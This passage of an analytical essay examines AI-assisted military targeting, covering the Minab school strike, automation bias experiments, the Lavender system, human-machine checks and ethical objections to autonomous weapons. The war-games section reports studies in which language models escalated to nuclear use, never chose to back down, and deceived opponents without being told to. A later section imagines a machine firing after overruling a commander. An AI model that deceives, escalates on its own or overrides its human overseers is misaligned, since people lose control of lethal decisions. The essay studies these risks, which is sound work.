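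His preference for predetermined rules has a related difficulty. A sensible rule for new situations would be to hold fire or ask for help, but it only works if the system can detect that a situation is new. Models can give confident answers about inputs unlike anything in their training data. The Patriot's older, hand-written criteria had a similar weakness, since they matched the Tornado to a type of missile.

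Ramos's argument is also weaker than it first looks. His own mistake in 2009 was about where his men were firing, not what anyone intended, so software that tracked every Ranger's position might have caught it. His claim that AI "computes; it does not judge" doesn't establish whether a person or a machine would kill fewer innocent people, because a program could accurately tell bombers from children without understanding either.

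A trial could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would give the model and tired soldiers under time pressure encounters whose locations and tactics were missing from the model's training data, then count wrongful strikes and missed threats. They would mainly compare how much worse the model and the soldiers each did than in familiar cases. Ramos would be right about those situations if the model's results fell much further than the soldiers', and Santoro would be right if the soldiers' results fell just as far.

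The researchers should run the trial twice. In one version the soldiers would see only the model's video, and in the other they could also hear the street, talk to an interpreter and use what they knew of the area. If the soldiers did better than the model only in the second version, their advantage would come from better information rather than better judgement. To test whether the model misjudges intent because it lacks data, the researchers could train it on more and more examples and see whether its errors in unfamiliar places kept falling.

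Scoring the answers would be difficult because people killed in a real strike can't be asked what they intended. Feldstein told the hearing that the Pentagon should collect data from its operations and review whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. Without such records, researchers would have to stage encounters with actors, who may not behave like frightened civilians. For now, Santoro's case is stronger when the operator works from a screen showing the same data the machine uses, and Ramos's is stronger when soldiers are close enough to see a face, shout a warning or wait.

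### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

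Official findings on the strike are incomplete. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March the US military's preliminary inquiry had pointed to American responsibility. KEYT reports that in April investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which carried out the strike. The Pentagon still had not published them in October, and The Straits Times reported that officials meant to wait until after the November elections at the earliest. Most of what outsiders know about the contents therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Separately, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a UN-backed mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House dismissed the UN body the mission reports to.

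The mistake started years before the war. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years, but the database still listed it as a military site.

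The attack plan then left little time to find the mistake. It covered more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had only days to assess and approve them after negotiations with Iran collapsed, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that the Maven Smart System cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site and remained confident that it was military. Central Command had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the site.

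Early accounts disagreed about whether AI had selected the school. In April, Küsters and Conradie (2026) wrote in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that it appeared increasingly certain that Claude, working within Maven, had identified it as a target. Later reporting does not support this. Officials had already told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former military leaders said the compound probably came from a list Americans had compiled over decades, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that the school was among them, and the false record was older than the system.

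AI nevertheless seems to have had a part in the failure. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. Albergotti describes another check that may have gone unused. Software can compare old and new satellite images, but reviewers would normally ask for this only after noticing an anomaly, so it would not help if nobody suspected an error. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison.

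On the available evidence, people created the false record and failed to correct it, while AI helped them work faster and may have reassured them by not flagging a problem. The full report could change this account. The officials who described it also had reasons to emphasise some failures, such as the staffing cuts, over others.

Albergotti uses the strike to argue for more AI. He thinks software probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the anomalies were real or how many bad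 records the tools missed.

Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, accepts that most accounts blame human error for the strike, but thinks it shows the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. She argues that the faster connected systems work, the harder it becomes for people to notice a mistake and stop.

The strike supports a cross-check that runs on every target, whether or not anyone has doubts, and that searches outside the database, in sources such as other agencies' notes, older images and public websites. A person would have to resolve each conflict before a strike could go ahead. Slower work alone would not have been enough, since analysts had about seven years after the 2019 note to correct the database, and neither would more software that consulted only that database. But the cross-check brings back Hehir's concern about speed. If it had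 flagged one target in ten, staff would have had about 100 cases to investigate in a few days. A force that kept to its timetable would have had to drop those targets or approve them without looking properly.

### How machine errors differ

A bad rule in a targeting program affects every target that fits it, while an officer who misreads a compound makes one mistake. The number of strikes in Iran makes such repeated mistakes especially dangerous. Küsters and Conradie cite Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, who said that only about 90% of the targets AI systems had identified in Gaza were legitimate. Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. Nobody has published an error rate for those strikes, but a 10% rate would mean 400 wrongful strikes. Human analysts might make mistakes at the same rate, but they would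 take far longer to produce 4,000 targets.

Even a very rare error can kill if a machine has enough chances to make it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made this point about the Patriot missile system. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties over Iraq in 2003, within range of dozens of batteries, so the system had a vast number of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

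Repetition also has an advantage, since engineers can correct every copy of a program at once, while an army cannot retrain all its captains overnight. But the engineers first have to notice the fault. The operator monitoring that Santoro proposes would probably catch a program that suddenly marked every white van as hostile. It would have been little use in Minab, where the school was one wrong entry among more than 1,000 targets and the overall pattern may have looked normal.

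Machines can also fail abruptly when conditions change. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the Washington hearing that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output, and that investigators may be unable to work out afterwards why a complex system made a recommendation. An exhausted soldier usually gets worse gradually, and his colleagues may notice. A program's confidence scores can stay just as high when it is used in a new city where people dress and drive differently.

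An enemy will look for such conditions and try to create them. People are easy to deceive too, but sentries may not all fall for the same trick, while every copy of a program will until someone fixes it. Cross-checks give the enemy new ways to deceive the system. If fighters learn that a targeting system searches the internet for schools, they can protect their barracks by making a website for a fake school at the same address.

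### Language models in war games

Some people hope that AI could restrain political leaders and senior commanders as well as crews. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, describes this hope before arguing against it. Under just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible, nobody should start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. Leaders often ignore this principle because they overestimate their chances or act from fear or a desire for revenge. Software has no grievances and feels no pressure to agree with advisers, so it might warn leaders against a war they cannot win.

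In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, some against each other and some against copies of themselves, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. According to Küsters and Conradie's summary of the study, the models also deceived their opponents without being told to, and none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Crises escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible, whereas deterrence theory predicts that credible threats prevent attacks.

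An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five older models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns and could choose among 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few simulations ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Neither study compared the models with people in the same game, so we can't conclude from them that a model would escalate more than a human leader. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models' simulated teams broadly resembled the human ones but could be more aggressive. The experts knew they were playing a game, and the models may also have responded as if to a game, since their training texts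 include many stories and exercises in which crises end in war. Developers have also released newer models since all three studies.

The results count most against letting a language model decide whether to escalate. They are weaker evidence against using a model that can only warn, because a warning does not itself launch an attack. Even so, an adviser is supposed to give a leader every serious option, and models that never chose to back down may also be slow to recommend it. Küsters and Conradie conclude only that general-purpose models do not acquire restraint automatically. Engineers could try to train them to show restraint, but they would have to decide how much is right, and a model that always advised retreat would be dangerous in a different way.

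Renic's own objection is about the question a leader puts to the machine. In February 2022 many experts in Russia and the West expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Troop numbers, money and equipment are much easier to put into a database than morale and luck, so a model might well have made the same prediction. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on statistics such as enemy dead and misjudged how long their opponents would go on fighting. These are analogies, not tests of AI, and a well-designed system might take more into account than analysts did in the 1960s. But people still have to define success before software can estimate its probability. NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in much doubt, and a model could have forecast it correctly. But that forecast would not have covered the country's later collapse unless a leader had asked about it.

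## What happens when humans and machines check each other

If commanders and machines both make mistakes, an obvious response is to have each check the other. How much this helps depends on how accurate the machine is, how often it makes the same mistakes as the commander, and how people behave once they have a machine to rely on. Arithmetic shows why accuracy and shared mistakes matter, but only experiments and experience can show how people behave.

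### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A commander proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrongful and 900 are valid. A machine with a veto checks them all and stops 80% of the wrongful strikes and, by mistake, 10% of the valid ones. The veto prevents 80 wrongful strikes and lets 20 through. It also blocks 90 valid strikes, which become missed threats.

Only 80 of the machine's 170 alarms, or 47%, are right. The machine judges most strikes correctly, but valid strikes outnumber wrongful ones by nine to one, so even a 10% error rate among the valid ones produces 90 false alarms. A commander who notices that most alarms are mistaken will be tempted to ignore them. The veto is still worth having if leaders consider a wrongful strike slightly worse than a missed threat, since it prevents 80 wrongful strikes while blocking 90 valid ones.

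If 60 of the 100 wrongful strikes come from faulty data that the machine also uses, such as an old record that lists a school as a barracks, the machine catches none of those 60. It catches 80% of the other 40, which is 32, so 68 wrongful strikes remain. It still blocks 90 valid strikes, so only 26% of its alarms are now right. A wrongful strike would have to be almost three times as bad as a missed threat to justify the veto. Engineers who tested the machine against the same faulty records would miss the problem, because they would count each strike on the school as correct.

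Finally, suppose the software also helps staff prepare targets faster, and the commander proposes 3,000 strikes with the same proportion of errors. The force carries out 204 wrongful strikes, about twice as many as the commander would have ordered without the machine, even though the share of its strikes that are wrongful has fallen from 10% to 7.7%.

| Arrangement | Strikes proposed | Wrongful strikes carried out | Valid strikes blocked | Wrongful share of strikes carried out |
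|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander alone | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Veto, no shared errors | 1,000 | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Veto, 60 shared errors | 1,000 | 68 | 90 | 7.7% |
| Same veto, three times the strikes | 3,000 | 204 | 270 | 7.7% |

The machine could make strikes more accurate and still double the number of wrongful strikes, if the force carried out many more strikes overall. The extra strikes might shorten the war, so the rise in wrongful strikes does not settle whether the force should use the machine.

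The results are much worse if the machine can order strikes. Suppose the commander has declined another 1,000 targets, of which 50 were lawful and 950 were not. The same machine can now order strikes on any target it classifies as lawful. It recognises 90% of lawful targets, so it orders 45 valid strikes. It also mistakes 20% of unlawful targets for lawful ones, so it orders 190 wrongful strikes. About four in five of its 235 strikes would hit the wrong people or objects.

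The machine is as accurate as before, but real threats are rare among targets a commander has already rejected. Engineers could make it more cautious, but for half its orders to be right while it still found 45 threats, it could mistake at most about 5% of the unlawful targets for lawful ones. A machine accurate enough to veto strikes may therefore be far too inaccurate to order them.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

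The example assumes that the commander proposes the same mixture of strikes with or without the machine. In practice, people may become less careful when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of warning without adequate checking, weakens the human's check on the machine. People also tend to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. This is called algorithm aversion, and it weakens the machine's check on the human.

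Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an early experiment on automation bias that used a simplified flight simulator. The 80 students each worked alone at a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had software that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the software could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

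The software failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students using it noticed 59% of these, while students without it noticed 97%. The software also gave six wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and on average the students followed about four of them. Students with the software still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for the others, because it helped them with the many events it announced correctly.

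The students guessed that the software announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so too much faith in it does not explain this result. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors. Warning people that a system is fallible may therefore do little if they still don't feel responsible for watching for trouble themselves.

Button-pressing experiments with students are weak evidence of how professionals behave, but trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Artificial Intelligence in Military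 Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes a small 1992 NASA study in which an automatic checklist recommended shutting down one engine while other instruments showed worse damage to another engine. Three-quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the engine it recommended, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist.

The same effect could cancel the benefit of a veto. If the machine in the worked example lets through only 20% of wrongful strikes, the commander would have to propose five times as many wrongful strikes before the benefit disappeared. But if the machine misses the shared errors and lets through 68%, a rise from 100 wrongful proposals to about 147 would be enough, assuming the same mixture of causes. Some of the staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab reportedly expected their software to flag outdated intelligence, but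 a machine using the same records will miss that kind of error.

Military identification tasks have produced more complicated results. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice labelled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer.

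People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These differences are small, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants had answered only 53% of the practice rounds correctly, barely better than tossing a coin, so they had good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence of how people differ in their reliance on AI than of who relies on it too much.

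*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured mistakes more directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets were more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser, whether human or AI, had been thoroughly tested.

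This is encouraging for anyone who wants officers to supervise machines, but it does not show that military training was the cause. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the cadets had also volunteered, and they took part three years after the public did. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, the error that was so common in Skitka's simulator, because participants got a second chance to answer only if they had received advice.

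Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept a correct answer in those trials was not rejecting advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept their answers because they were confident, not because they distrusted the AI.

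Famous accidents do not settle whether trusting machines too much or too little is more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues present Iran Air 655 as algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. French and Lindsay present it as automation bias, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and nobody disagreed. The official investigation found that Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but the crew misidentified it, which fits neither account well.

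### Whether two are better than one

A person and an AI working together can do better than either alone if each catches the other's mistakes, but in most experiments they have not. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On a standardised scale where a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, people with AI did 0.64 better on average than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

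Whether pairing people with an AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than people alone by an average of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another task from the same research project, detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. A person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the systems reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice.

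These results are a problem for the view that machines should advise and humans should decide. They suggest that giving a human the last word helps most where the human was already better than the machine, and loses some of the machine's advantage where the machine was better. If accuracy were all that mattered, this would favour letting the machine decide where it is better.

The review's findings may not apply directly to strikes, because the participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the experiments often measured overall accuracy, which counts a false alarm and a missed case equally. A commander may also not know whether the human or the machine is better. A machine that beats people in tests may do worse than they do in an unfamiliar city, where a person could have corrected it if the tests had not led to that person's removal. Still, the review is a strong reason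 to doubt that giving a human the final say automatically makes a system more accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explaining the AI's answer, or showing how confident it was, made no significant difference to the pair's performance. They think dividing the task might work better, with the AI given only the parts it does clearly better than people. Only three of the experiments assigned parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The idea still fits the narrow kind of machine veto, in which software checks an aiming point against a list of hospitals and people judge what the van's driver intends.

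Averages also don't show who suffers from the remaining mistakes. French, in *War and Technology*, argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number. She thinks it would be wrong to use a system that decides which wounded soldiers to treat first if it consistently underestimates the survival chances of one race or sex, even if it makes fewer mistakes than medics. Suppose that all 20 wrongful strikes the veto fails to stop hit one ethnic group because the software misreads its traditional dress. That would be a serious injustice, but switching off the veto would allow the 80 wrongful strikes it prevents. A force could keep the veto and require a separate human check whenever the target might belong to that group.

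### Lavender and the approval button

People in all of these experiments could at least consider the machine's advice, but in a real targeting office a person may approve its output after barely examining it. The best-known allegation that this has happened concerns Lavender, a decision-support system that Israel has used in Gaza to search for suspected fighters.

Bo quotes a 2024 report by +972 Magazine in which an anonymous source said that personnel often acted only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions. The source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

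The Israeli army gave a different account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it was a list of people approved for attack, and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Neither those rules nor one source's experience shows whether analysts in every unit actually did so.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point in a footnote to a study of another subject and did not investigate it independently.

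The accounts imply different faults. If the testimony is accurate, the check could have caught a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male trader it had marked because he kept changing phone numbers. If Kahn and colleagues are right, an analyst could have spent an hour on the trader's file and still approved the strike, because commanders had decided that a doubtful match was good enough. Longer reviews would remedy the first fault but do little about the second.

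Records could show which account is closer to the truth if they include how long analysts spent on each name, what evidence they opened and how many names they rejected. A low rejection rate would not prove that the review was a formality, since an accurate system would also produce few names to reject. Investigators would therefore also have to re-examine a sample of approved names using evidence that Lavender did not have.

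Witnesses at the congressional hearing of September 2026 thought the problem extended well beyond one system. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn said, as Military Times reported. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. She said that whoever makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when AI speeds up the process, it becomes hard to tell afterwards whether anybody exercised real judgement before a strike.

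Their testimony identifies what a useful approval requires, but not how often approvals fall short. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, estimates that a force carrying out 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, as the United States reportedly did in Iran, has about 86 seconds for each decision. This holds only if one team handles the strikes one after another. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each.

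Extra time helps only if the reviewers have information of their own. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that without it, their oversight may be an illusion. In the worked example, a reviewer who consults only the faulty database will approve all 60 shared errors, whether the review takes 20 seconds or a day.

Mysyshyn wants militaries to test AI systems under realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt them. A military could also test the operators by mixing known false targets into a training exercise, run at the pace of a real campaign, and counting how many they reject. If the operators approve nearly all of the false targets, their review offers civilians almost no protection.

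### Making the checks work

Some simple remedies have done badly in experiments. In another study, Skitka had 144 students work with the flight software alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and some were told in training that they must verify every one. None of these measures significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about the two typical mistakes did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second person in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner with no other duties might have helped more, though reviewers in a busy headquarters will often have other duties too.

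Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible.

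#### The human judges first

A commander could record a judgement before seeing the machine's. The machine could not then influence the commander's first impression, and there would be a record of each disagreement to study later. Participants in both aircraft-identification experiments judged first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's advice first, so they do not show whether judging first reduced such mistakes.

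It may also make people cling to their first answer. A commander who has written down that the van is hostile may find it harder to accept a warning that the crew has followed the wrong van. And the method takes time, which a ship under attack may not have.

Judging first is even harder when the machine proposes the target, because an analyst cannot form an opinion about a man whom Lavender has not yet flagged. But the army could give the analyst the evidence about him without the machine's score, and mix in the files of people the machine had not flagged. The analyst would then have to read the files, because nothing would show which ones the machine had selected.

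#### The machine offers only options

French and Lindsay propose that AI should generate options and never make decisions. It could process information quickly, challenge assumptions and set out the advantages and drawbacks of several courses of action. Their central rule is that it must never present only one option, because a single suggestion becomes "the voice of authority" and people defer to it.

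French describes an incident in her other work that illustrates the danger. In Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine, had orders to destroy three tanks at the edge of a poor community. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards it. His superiors and his soldiers urged him to fire, but something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The enemy had abandoned the tanks, and the children had been playing in them. French asks how much harder it would have been to hold fire if an AI had also identified the tanks as urgent targets. A list of options that included pulling back behind cover might have made it easier for him to act on his hesitation, although he would have had only seconds to read it.

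French and Lindsay also discuss Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb killed one of their own. Researchers concluded that the marines had missed signs that should have reassured them, such as a car riding too high to be full of explosives. French and Lindsay imagine software that would report that a car appears to be civilian and isn't carrying a heavy load, then leave the decision to the marines. They compare it to the dissenting voice in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, where participants found it easier to defy an authority once somebody else had questioned it.

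Some evidence supports the concern about single suggestions. French cites a study of flight planning in which 40% of pilots who received a computer-generated plan reasoned less, or not at all, about uncertain conditions and deferred to mistaken recommendations. But this does not show that several suggestions would have made them think harder, since they might have chosen the first on the list.

Whoever writes the list of options also influences the choice. The War on the Rocks article calls this the "triage trap", in which software determines which options the commander sees. If the list for the white van contains only a missile, a drone and a roadside ambush, every option kills the driver. Designers could reduce the problem by always including "hold fire" and "find out more", with an estimate of what would be lost by choosing each.

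French and Lindsay do not quite follow their own rule. In another of their examples, the software warns that there are probably civilians ahead, that nobody is shooting and that the rules of engagement prohibit firing unless fired upon, so the soldiers may only hold fire. The warning is useful because it is clear, and adding alternatives would make it less so. It would be more consistent to require several options when the machine suggests an attack, but allow a single plain warning when it advises restraint. Automation bias could still lead soldiers to accept a mistaken warning and miss a threat, but it could not lead them to attack someone they would otherwise have spared.

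The War on the Rocks article proposes a more combative AI, one that acts as a permanent opponent and tests each recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general wanted a human to raise objections, and this AI could do that for every strike. However, commanders will soon stop listening to an opponent that objects to everything. Its objections would help only if it raised them selectively and commanders knew how often earlier ones had been right.

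#### Operators watch the pattern

Santoro would have operators monitor the system over many strikes instead of second-guessing each one. This is a better way to find some weaknesses that are hard to see in a single case. French describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately built a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Until the researchers revealed this, many of the graduate students who saw the program's answers trusted it, even though they had taken a course in machine learning.

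Monitoring is slow, though, and relies on evidence from strikes that have already happened. Suppose that 7.7% of a force's strikes are wrongful and a software fault doubles that share. After 20 strikes, the expected number of wrongful ones would be about three instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. After 200, it would be about 31 instead of 15, which is much harder to dismiss, but by then the fault would have caused about 15 additional wrongful strikes. Monitoring can protect people from later strikes, but protecting the first victims requires a check before anyone fires.

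The two kinds of check can support each other. Commanders could use a record of past alarms to learn whether 47% or 26% of them had been right, and so how seriously to take the next one. They could also see whether crews had begun to propose more careless strikes since the machine arrived. To collect this record, investigators would have to find out who was in each vehicle or building, because a count based on the original intelligence would repeat its mistakes. They would also have to examine some of the strikes the machine blocked, or they would not learn how many threats it had missed.

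The Pentagon may struggle to collect the data Feldstein calls for. Military Times reported that a review by the department's inspector general, released in May, had found problems in its programme for reducing civilian harm. Staff had left or moved to other work, a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, and the platform that managed data on civilian harm had lost its funding.

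## Whether a human decision matters even when it is less accurate

Better records might one day show that a machine identifies targets more reliably than the people who use it. Suppose a force has observed one machine for years, in cities and deserts, and investigated every case. It finds that out of 1,000 white vans that approach its bases, the best commander it has ever had would wrongly strike 20 and fail to attack 30 lawful targets. The machine would wrongly strike five and fail to attack 20 lawful targets. The force now proposes to let the machine decide which vans to attack, even when the commander on the spot has refused.

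These numbers are hypothetical, and no such machine exists. Imagining one lets us set aside the objection that machines make too many mistakes and see which others remain. Philosophers call an objection deontological if it would apply however good the results were. Most of the objections below were aimed at autonomous weapons, whose users may never have considered the particular person the weapon kills. The imagined machine can go further and overrule a person who has looked at the van and decided to let it pass.

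### Deciding afresh

Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, accepted that machines might become more accurate than people. He still believed that for each use of force "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold", in a passage that Heller quotes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing is so serious that whoever decides on it must appreciate its gravity each time.
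2. Only a being that has a moral sense and can itself die is able to do this.
3. The machine has no moral sense and cannot die.
4. A human must therefore decide about each van, even if humans make more mistakes.

Heller replies that the machine follows people's instructions and doesn't decide anything. It may be instructed to fire if the camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise to keep searching. When it kills, the people who chose what it would attack have decided to kill. Militaries have used such weapons for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close. Soldiers who shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself don't know exactly whom they will hit either.

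When people approve a machine's instructions in January, they make a decision about a class of vans. That doesn't show that anyone made a new decision about the driver who appears in June, who was only a possible member of that class when they gave their approval. Older weapons such as torpedoes are also imperfect precedents, because long use doesn't prove that a practice is right, and a torpedo in deep water is unlikely to hit civilians.

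Heller's reply is weakest when the machine overrules someone. If the commander has examined the van and refused to fire, there are two human decisions, a general one by the designers and a specific one by the commander. A machine that fires anyway carries out the designers' decision and overrides the commander's. Heller was defending weapons that replace soldiers, where this conflict need not arise.

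### What the killer feels and risks

Other critics think that people who kill in war should bear a moral burden or face personal risk. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Heller quotes, fear that militaries will use machines so that no soldier has to bear the moral burden of killing. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue that honour in combat requires people to risk sacrifice.

The demand for risk is difficult to defend. Snipers, bomber crews and drone pilots all try to kill without exposing themselves, and a commander at a screen is no safer if a machine makes the decision. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who has other objections to autonomous weapons, argues that it is wrong to order soldiers to take deadly risks that their mission doesn't require. He even concludes that there is a duty to fight remotely whenever possible.

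Heller also doubts that many soldiers reflect on the meaning of killing during a firefight, when most just want to survive. Some suffer afterwards for having killed, but several studies have found much less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. One drone pilot described the work as "like a video game". Heller adds that people who program or activate an autonomous weapon may also feel the burden of killing.

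If killing is hard on those who do it, they may do less of it. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, argues that war should never be easy and that emotions such as empathy and caution restrain violence. She quotes the ethicist Morkevicius, who thinks awareness of life's fragility makes people treat killing as morally serious, "at least on our better days". But soldiers are sometimes angry or frightened, and the imagined machine kills fewer innocent people than they do without feeling anything. Its record, however, covers only the vans it has assessed, so it doesn't show whether leaders would start more operations if they no longer had to ask anyone to kill.

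### Acting for the right reasons

Bradley Strawser, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins object to autonomous weapons because they think someone who kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons, such as to protect other people. A machine that classifies a van as a target and fires doesn't act for any reason. They conclude that something is morally wrong with the killing even if the van was full of fighters.

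Purves, Jenkins and Strawser base their argument on how people judge soldiers. They compare two soldiers who have killed only lawful targets, one to defend his comrades and the other because he hates the enemy's race. Most people would object to sending the second man to war, and would object more if the army made a policy of recruiting such men. They think an autonomous weapon resembles a sociopath, who may follow the rules but feels no moral reason to do so.

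Part of the objection to the racist soldier is surely that he may start killing civilians once nobody is watching. Given the machine's record, we don't have this worry about it. The soldier also acts for bad reasons, and acting for no reasons, as the machine does, seems less objectionable. And if the machine is a tool, the reasons that matter may be those of the people who use it. A force that fires a missile to protect the soldiers at its gate acts for a good reason, even though the missile has none. Purves and Jenkins later moved towards this view. In a work with Michael Skerker that Heller cites, they doubted that a weapon could break the relationship between its user and its target unless the weapon were a full moral agent.

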